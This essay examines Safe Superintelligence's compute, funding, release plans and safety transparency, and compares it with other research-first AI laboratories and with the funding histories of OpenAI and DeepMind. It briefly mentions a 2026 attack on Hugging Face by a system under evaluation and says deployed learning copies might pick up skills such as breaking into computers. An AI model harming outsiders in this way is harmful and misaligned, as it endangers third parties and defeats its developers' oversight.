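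The following figures are invented to show how the argument works, except that the rival's research budget is close to a public estimate for OpenAI that Patel mentioned:

| Billions of dollars a year (illustrative) | Large rival | SSI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending | 20 | 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Left after serving users | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Left after staff, sales and product work | 5 | 0.8 | 6.25 to 1 |
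| For each line of research (five at the rival, one at SSI) | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 to 1 |

The first two deductions are reasonable, but they still leave the rival with 6.25 times as much compute for research. The last one makes the two amounts nearly equal, but it is the least secure. A rival can move all its research compute to one project once it looks promising, which would bring the ratio back to 6.25. SSI may also pursue more than one line of research. Patel asked how it would choose among 50 ideas, and if it tested even five at once, the rival would again have 6.25 times as much compute for each.

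Patel also pointed out that companies like OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever didn't dispute the figure, but said that what matters is how a company uses its compute, and that SSI had enough to convince itself and everyone else that its approach was correct.

That may not hold for an idea that, like the transformer, shows its full value only at scale. Sutskever accepted that more compute helps in building the best possible system, so his argument applies more to finding the idea than to finishing the product.

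### "Maybe"

Patel then asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, and Sutskever answered "Maybe." He still liked the idea of staying out of the market but gave two reasons the plan might change. One, which he called pragmatic, was that superintelligence might take a long time. The other was that he saw a lot of value in the best AI being out in the world and affecting it.

He thinks people, including most who work on AI, can't imagine powerful AI from a description. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do is nothing like watching an AI do it, and compared the problem to a young person trying to imagine being old and frail. For this reason, he had come over the previous year to see releasing AI early and in stages as more important, and he said this might change SSI's plans.

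Sutskever also predicted that once AI felt powerful, governments and the public would want to do something about it, fierce competitors would start to cooperate on safety, and AI companies would become "much more paranoid". The events of 2026, including OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack and its leaders' call for shared limits, fit this prediction fairly well. But the attack happened during an evaluation, so a product launch wasn't needed to alarm the company. The attack also shows that a laboratory can harm outsiders with a system it has never released.

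Patel had a different reason for wanting early release. He couldn't think of another field of engineering in which people had made something safe mostly by thinking about it beforehand. Aeroplanes now crash less often, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used both, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release. It remains an open question how capable the first released system should be.

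SSI would also be training its system while deploying it, because the fast learner Sutskever hopes to build would pick up many of its skills on the job. This makes gradual release more useful but harder to control. A safety test on the first day would cover a system that had barely started learning. Six months later, one copy might know medicine and another how to break into computers, so SSI would have to keep testing the copies or restrict what they could learn. Sutskever also expects strong economic pressure to use such learners widely, unless regulation prevents it. Patel added that if the copies pooled what they learned in every job, the combined system could become superintelligent without anyone improving the algorithm.

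Sutskever also expects that a release would show competitors that something different was possible, and that they would try to figure out how the new system worked. Showing AI to the world early could therefore start the kind of race that SSI wanted to avoid.

### Funding, chips and a departure

SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch. In February 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup* that it was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) puts the 2025 funding at $2 billion and the valuation at $32 billion. That $2 billion and the initial $1 billion make up the $3 billion that Sutskever mentioned to Patel.

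Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, invested in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026. The companies didn't disclose the terms, but CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* reports that a person briefed on the deal put the investment at $5 billion. That would bring the company's total funding to $8 billion, which matches the figure from The Economist cited in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

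Other reports give a lower total. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites "more than $7 billion" from the data company PitchBook, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* gives $7 billion. Neither article breaks the total down. The $7 billion figure could come from counting the 2025 round at the roughly $1 billion first reported, or from leaving out the first round. The $8 billion figure is better supported because it matches what Sutskever said SSI had before Nvidia's investment.

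Reuters reported in April 2025 that SSI had mainly been using TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for its research. SSI's new deal with Nvidia gives it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest hardware platform. *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) says the deal will increase SSI's compute "by an order of magnitude", or about tenfold, and doesn't mention Google. In the announcement, Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up".

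Eight months earlier he had said SSI had enough compute to prove its approach. The two statements are compatible if small experiments went well and SSI now needs to test whether the results hold at a larger scale. But a founder announcing a large investment would probably say something similar even if the results were ambiguous.

Nvidia's decision to invest is slightly better evidence. The two companies say Nvidia invested after "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research, and Nvidia's engineers should be able to tell a serious idea from an empty one. However, the deal came together within weeks, and Nvidia sells the chips that SSI will use. Globes expects SSI to return the investment by buying chips, in which case Nvidia would risk less than the headline figure suggests. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia spoke of several significant research milestones, but the joint announcement doesn't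 list any.

Gross, who knew the research and was then SSI's chief executive, had already left to join Meta in mid-2025. Patel suggested that this would have been unlikely if SSI had been making many breakthroughs. Sutskever answered that Meta had tried to buy the company while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation. He had refused, but Gross "in some sense said yes" and was able to turn much of his stake into cash. Nobody else from SSI went to Meta.

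That explains why someone might leave even a promising company. Gross could see far more of the work than any outsider, so his departure is some evidence that SSI was not close to success in 2025, but a single departure is weak evidence. Sutskever and Levy now run the company, which has about 50 employees.

### The August rumour

In early August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. Later that month, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. His firm has also invested in SSI, but he didn't name the model or its developer. 机器之心 reports that the commentator Andrew Curran then described a breakthrough in continual learning at a laboratory outside the leading group, and warned that he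 was passing on unverified rumours.

People concluded from these hints that SSI was about to release a model that could keep learning. Globes described a system that updates its parameters while it reads a document, which would be a form of test-time training. It also quoted a Toronto researcher who claimed to have tried an unnamed, secretive company's model, which seemed to know everything the researcher had written in 15 years. Even if this is true, a model with fixed parameters and a good search tool could do much the same, so the anecdote doesn't show that anyone has solved continual learning.

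FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, wrote on 14 November that SSI had not released a model, product, paper or public research demonstration in its 29 months of existence. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gave an 8% chance that SSI would release anything by the end of the year. If SSI releases something before 2029, FutureSearch considers a research publication or public demonstration the most likely first step, at 29%, followed by a hosted model or developer access, at 24%.

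The missed date is weak evidence about SSI's research because the company never announced a release date. Baker may have been wrong, or SSI may have delayed a model that exists. SSI has no customers, so it can delay a release without explaining why, and its plan was partly meant to allow this.

### Whether withholding products makes AI safer

The same freedom makes SSI hard to trust, because outsiders can't check whether it is keeping safety ahead of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic at least publish safety reports on their models, and outside evaluators sometimes find problems that the companies missed. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories meet comparable standards. The paper doesn't mention SSI, but SSI has published nothing that would show whether it meets them.

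SSI could reply that small research models kept inside a laboratory endanger nobody, and that publishing its methods would help less careful developers. This was a good reply when SSI had little compute, but it is less convincing now that the company is about to have ten times as much, especially after the attack on Hugging Face. SSI could accept outside scrutiny without publishing its methods. It showed Nvidia its research in confidence before Nvidia invested, and it could do the same for independent safety evaluators.

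Keeping a system in-house also means finding its failures more slowly. If a model does something dangerous once in every million conversations, 50 employees who each have 100 conversations with it a day would see the failure about once every 200 days. Users of a public product who have 10 million conversations a day would see it about ten times a day. Automated tests can run that many conversations, but someone has to think of the situations to test, and users do things that testers don't think of.

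In a product, however, each of those failures affects a real customer. That may be an acceptable way to learn about a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not about a system that could take control of something important. The argument for learning from users is therefore strongest for early, weak versions, which is roughly the view Sutskever came to hold. SSI can also learn from other companies' mistakes without releasing anything, but the less its system resembles a language model, the less it will learn from them.

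SSI's promise to stay free of commercial pressure also depends on its investors. Globes reports that some of them are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, but names no source. His refusal to sell to Meta suggests that he can resist pressure. Resisting is easier when the company has plenty of money, and the Nvidia deal may use up money quickly as well as supply it.

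In the illustrative table, SSI spends $0.8 billion a year on research. If all of that went to compute, ten times as much compute would cost $8 billion a year at the same prices, which is as much as SSI has raised in total. If the new chips did the same work for a quarter of the price, that compute would cost $2 billion a year, and $8 billion would last from 2026 to about 2030. That is the earliest date in Sutskever's forecast for a system that learns as well as a person. Unless such a system arrives by then, or SSI spends much less than this, it will have to raise more money or find something to sell.

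The last objection is that SSI has no published method for making superintelligence safe. GZERO Media complained that Sutskever had said little about what he wanted the system to do, and asked whether it would count as safe if it perpetuated racial bias. Sutskever could answer that bias is a separate problem from catastrophe, which is his main concern. But he didn't give Patel a method for preventing catastrophe either. Patel asked more than once what set SSI's approach apart. Sutskever, who called the company "an attempt", said its technical approach was different and was based on ideas about generalisation that might or might not turn out to be correct.

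This is an honest description of early research, and no other company has a proven method to compare it with. FutureSearch says that Sutskever has not ruled out publishing safety work while keeping SSI's capability research private. That may be difficult if he is right about generalisation, because the same discovery would make the system both safe and capable, and competitors could learn how to build it from a full explanation of its safety. SSI could still publish the results of safety tests, or let outsiders run their own, without revealing how it trained the system.

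## Other laboratories that put research before products

SSI is the best known of many young companies that raise money for long-term research before they have much to sell. The Economist counted 29 such companies that had started within two years and raised $23 billion between them, according to Singh. Leonis Capital, a venture-capital firm, counted 119 that had received $94.3 billion since 2024.

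### Why the counts differ

Both counts average about $790 million per laboratory, so they differ mainly in which companies they include. Leonis includes Mistral, a French company that sells language models and takes in about $400 million a year. Mistral started in 2023, too early for The Economist's two-year window. Leonis also includes makers of humanoid robots, developers of autonomous military systems and companies that search for new drugs.

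The Economist also seems to have left out at least part of the funding for Project Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's company. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) describes the company as using AI to improve the manufacturing of cars and spacecraft. Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* puts its funding at $16.2 billion, which together with SSI's $8 billion would exceed The Economist's total for all 29.

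Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* gives a third count, of over 40 laboratories with $40 billion in funding, but only $15 billion of that went to laboratories pursuing general intelligence. Radical has invested in several of the companies it counts, so it has a reason to make the group look important. Still, the $15 billion figure is probably the best guide to how much money is funding the search for a different route to superintelligence.

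Fewer than 35% of the laboratories The Economist covered had released a commercial product, and only 16 of the 119 that Leonis covered had disclosed any revenue.

### Five different bets

The funding figures in this table come mainly from Etzioni and from FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*.

| Laboratory | Technical bet | Money raised | Released by November 2026 | Safety plan |
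|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | World models | $1.03 billion | No product | Controllable systems with built-in guardrails |
| Flapping Airplanes (Ben Spector and others) | Learning from less data | $1.18 billion | No product | None reported |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Reinforcement learning from experience | $1.1 billion | No product | None reported, though Silver has proposed rewards that users can correct |
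| Ndea (François Chollet and Mike Knoop) | Program search guided by neural networks | Not disclosed | A research paper | None reported |
| Thinking Machines Lab (Mira Murati) | AI that people can customise | Over $2 billion | Tinker, a training tool, and Inkling, a language model | Prevent misuse and share safety methods, code and data |

LeCun's design compares possible sequences of actions, so developers could make it safer by adding a large penalty to any sequence that breaks a guardrail. This works only if the system's world model correctly predicts the harm, just as a safety proof is reliable only if the model it is based on is accurate.

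FutureSearch's median date for a frontier model from AMI Labs is June 2039. If the company's first $1.03 billion had to last until then, it could spend just under $80 million a year. FutureSearch acknowledges that its test is a poor fit for AMI Labs, because the test relies partly on language model rankings and LeCun isn't trying to build a language model.

Flapping Airplanes is working on the problem closest to Sutskever's. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that Ben Spector, then a doctoral student at Stanford, approached investors with a new idea for training models but no planned product. The company raised $180 million in January 2026 at a $1.5 billion valuation. By October it had raised another $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, according to Newcomer's *AI Mania Pushes the VC Megafund Model to Its Limits*.

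Ámbito's *Neolabs* says Flapping Airplanes wants models to need less data and less compute. These aims can conflict, because a method might learn more from each example by using more compute on it. Outsiders also describe the company's technical approach differently. Radical lists it under energy-based models, which score how badly each complete answer fits the problem and then search for the answer with the lowest score. Such a model could learn from less data, but it wouldn't necessarily do so.

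Ineffable Intelligence's investors include the UK government's Sovereign AI fund, Sequoia, Nvidia and Google. Its $1.1 billion first round was the largest any European company had raised. Silver's approach requires both chips and simulated worlds in which to train agents. FutureSearch expects the company to have a frontier model in 2036, but its range runs from 2029 to never.

Ndea is the hardest of the five to assess financially, but it has published its method. Empirical Health's *20+ YC startups have recently published machine learning research* lists its paper *Searching Latent Program Spaces*. One network turns a few examples of a puzzle into a list of numbers that represents a program, and a second network applies the program to new cases. Before answering, the system adjusts the numbers until the program reproduces the examples. This is a concrete version of the guided search Chollet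 has asked for. Other researchers can test it because it works on public puzzles.

Thinking Machines called itself a research and product company from the start. Its tool, Tinker, lets customers train existing models on their own data without managing the computers. Its own model, Inkling, has 975 billion parameters, only some of which are active for each token. Inkling ranked thirteenth of about a hundred models on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out. FutureSearch thinks Thinking Machines is the laboratory most likely to become a great business without ever having the best model.

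### Institutes that answer to donors

Some organisations put research first because they exist to do safety research, and most of them don't have to earn a return for investors. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop his Scientist AI. LawZero started with about $30 million from donors and says its nonprofit status keeps it "insulated from market and government pressures".

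If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its top speed, LawZero's $30 million would pay for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough for one training run of roughly GPT-4's size, with nothing left for failed experiments or salaries. LawZero can test its ideas on small models, or on models that other organisations have released, but it would need far more money to find out whether the Scientist AI gets safer with scale.

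The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) has less need for large training runs because it works on definitions and proofs. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team. They want to repeat a change that Goldwasser helped bring about in cryptography. Researchers used to invent a code, wait for someone to break it and then patch it. Exact definitions of security replaced that habit. In one definition, an attacker chooses two messages and receives one of them encrypted. The code is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess which message it is with a probability noticeably above one half.

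A similar definition for AI would be much harder to write, for the same reason that a safety specification is hard to write. RESI also hopes to show which guarantees are impossible. That could be useful even if RESI never designs a safe system, because companies would know what not to promise. The institute uses frontier AI agents in its research, so it isn't fully independent of the companies whose work it wants to change.

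Conjecture, in London, has a similar mission but is a company with investors. Singh describes its main proposal, Cognitive Emulation, as an architecture that would limit an AI's capabilities and make it reason in ways people can follow. A deliberately limited system is probably harder to sell than one without those limits, so Conjecture could face commercial pressure that LawZero and RESI don't.

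Leonis groups safety research with some scientific AI and work on probabilistic methods. The nine laboratories in this group have about $1.9 billion, or 2% of the money Leonis counted. Investors find them unattractive because any revenue would come slowly, and Leonis suggests that universities and charities are more natural funders.

### How OpenAI came to need revenue

OpenAI also began with donors. It announced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with pledges of $1 billion. It later said it had received only about $130 million in donations. In 2018 its researchers calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling roughly every three and a half months since 2012. That is about elevenfold a year, faster than any charity can increase its donations for long.

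In March 2019 OpenAI said it was setting up a company, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars in the coming years for computers and staff. It said it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much while keeping to its mission. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI said in the same announcement that it would still concentrate on new technology, not commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had built safe AGI. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist then, and he gave Patel much the same answer about SSI's revenue six years later.

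The plan lasted 15 months. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that the obvious way to pay for compute was to build a product, but that this would change its focus. It intended to license some of its technology instead. But in June 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, explaining that commercial products were one way to make sure it had enough funding. It released ChatGPT in November 2022.

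These events could have happened without anyone losing interest in research. OpenAI's researchers had found that their most promising results came from larger models, which cost more than donors would give. OpenAI was selling to developers after four and a half years, though Etzioni cites its seven years without a consumer product as the precedent that today's investors have in mind.

### What Google's money did for DeepMind

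DeepMind, which started in London in 2010, had no AI product when Google bought it in January 2014, reportedly for over $500 million. Google was paying for its people and for a result that other researchers could examine. In December 2013, DeepMind had released a paper about a network that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen and the score. The network beat earlier methods on six games and an expert human player on three.

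Google then funded years of DeepMind research that earned little, including AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. Google's support gave DeepMind far more compute than a young company could have bought, and DeepMind had no customers to serve.

But DeepMind's founders no longer had the final say. They spent years asking Google for more legal independence, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. The combined group's main project became Gemini, Google's competitor to OpenAI's models. Google's wealth had protected DeepMind's research for nine years, until OpenAI threatened Google's own business. Silver, who led AlphaGo at DeepMind,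 has now chosen outside investors over a parent company.

### Whose money can wait

A single large investment only postpones the pressure that OpenAI felt. Today's laboratories have an easier start, since OpenAI and Anthropic together raised just $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding and the release of ChatGPT, by Radical's count. But frontier research costs much more now. Radical estimates that compute accounts for well over half of a typical laboratory's spending, and considers guaranteed access to compute a tighter constraint than money.

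A high valuation also adds pressure. Leonis gives the example of a superintelligence laboratory valued at $32 billion, as SSI was in 2025, that needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. If it ends up worth $100 billion, someone who invests today gets back only about 2.5 times their money, partly because later investors will own some of the company. A tenfold return would require a final value of nearly $400 billion. Even patient investors will eventually need such a company to have an enormous business.

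Nvidia can be more patient about products. It has invested in 34 of the 119 laboratories on Leonis's list, more than any venture-capital firm. Semafor's *Nvidia's frothy bet on Safe Superintelligence*, like Globes, suggests that much of the SSI investment will come back as chip purchases. If SSI spent $4 billion of the $5 billion on Nvidia's chips, at a 75% gross margin, Nvidia would recover $3 billion even if SSI never sold anything. However, this gives Nvidia an interest in research that uses more and more chips, the kind that led OpenAI to seek revenue. Thinking Machines has a deal with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of computing systems. Equipment on that scale costs tens of billions of dollars, many times what the laboratory has raised.

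Leonis thinks governments are suited to funding the slowest and most expensive research because they may value a new capability whether or not it makes money. The UK's investment in Ineffable Intelligence is an early example. Government funding could free a laboratory from needing customers, but the government would probably expect some say over who gets the technology.

Flapping Airplanes could also avoid the pressure if its research succeeds. If it needed only a hundredth of the usual compute, it could train a competitive model on the money it has already raised. However, Ámbito reports that its founders intend to sell the technology once it works, and that co-founder Asher Spector thinks even 10% more performance from each chip could be worth a lot.

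Donations come closest to removing commercial pressure, but they suit research that needs little compute. A parent company or government can wait longest for a return on an expensive programme, though the laboratory gives up independence. No arrangement combines SSI's scale with full independence and no eventual need for revenue.

FutureSearch also argues that waiting may be useless, because if language models keep improving and start to automate AI research, OpenAI or Anthropic will probably reach superintelligence before any of these laboratories has a frontier model. It concludes that their investors must be betting that this won't happen. But investors can also hope that a larger company will buy the laboratory for its staff, as Microsoft in effect did with Inflection AI in 2024. Leonis thinks this possibility limits investors' losses. Such a purchase would not protect a safety plan,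 since the researchers could end up working on the kind of products they had wanted to avoid.

### What outsiders can check

Published papers are the usual evidence that research is going well, and many AI companies have none. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues examined 317 AI companies that had reached valuations above $1 billion. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 52.4% of them had never led a paper. The correlation between a company's valuation and its number of papers was 0.017, which is practically zero.

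Nobody has peer-reviewed the study yet, and it covers AI companies of every kind, many of which never claimed to do basic research. China Science Daily points out that it also left out blog posts, technical reports and released code. In the same article, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face says that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights for others to verify the work.

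In 2025 Thinking Machines published experiments on a method that makes fine-tuning cheaper by training only a small set of added parameters. Hugging Face then published instructions for reproducing the results with its own free software, so Tinker's customers can check part of the science behind it without relying on a journal. Slightly more than half of The Economist's 29 laboratories have published code, but much of it is research demonstrations, which can show that a method works in one case without showing that it beats existing methods given the same data and compute.

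The best way to test a laboratory depends on what it claims. Flapping Airplanes could enter BabyLM, which sets the same limit on training words for everyone. AMI Labs could let outsiders choose tasks for a robot that its system has never practised. Ineffable Intelligence would have a convincing result if an agent that learned in one simulated world then needed much less experience in a different one. A company could pass these tests without a finished product and without revealing everything about its method.

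Investors can also release money in stages. Etzioni notes that biotechnology investors usually do this, paying for the next round of work when a drug achieves a specific scientific result. Suppose ten research ideas would cost $1 billion each, and only one will work. Funding all ten in full costs $10 billion. If a $100 million experiment on each idea can show whether it works, the investor spends $1 billion on the ten experiments and another $900 million to finish the successful one, for a total of $1.9 billion.

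Flapping Airplanes' two funding rounds look a little like stages, but neither Ámbito nor Newcomer mentions a scientific result that would explain why its valuation quadrupled in nine months. Leonis says the field lacks an equivalent of clinical trials, with agreed measurements and a regulator to judge them. Investors instead look at who has joined a company, how much compute it has secured and how keen other investors are. Thinking Machines sought a $50 billion valuation in late 2025, about four times its previous one, although its published research had changed little. It didn't complete the round.

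Staged funding risks ending work too early on an idea that, like the transformer, shows its full value only at scale. Investors could reduce this risk by paying for tests at several sizes and continuing if the new method's advantage grows. The laboratory would have to agree in advance on what to measure, but founders who can raise $1 billion without such an agreement have little reason to accept one.
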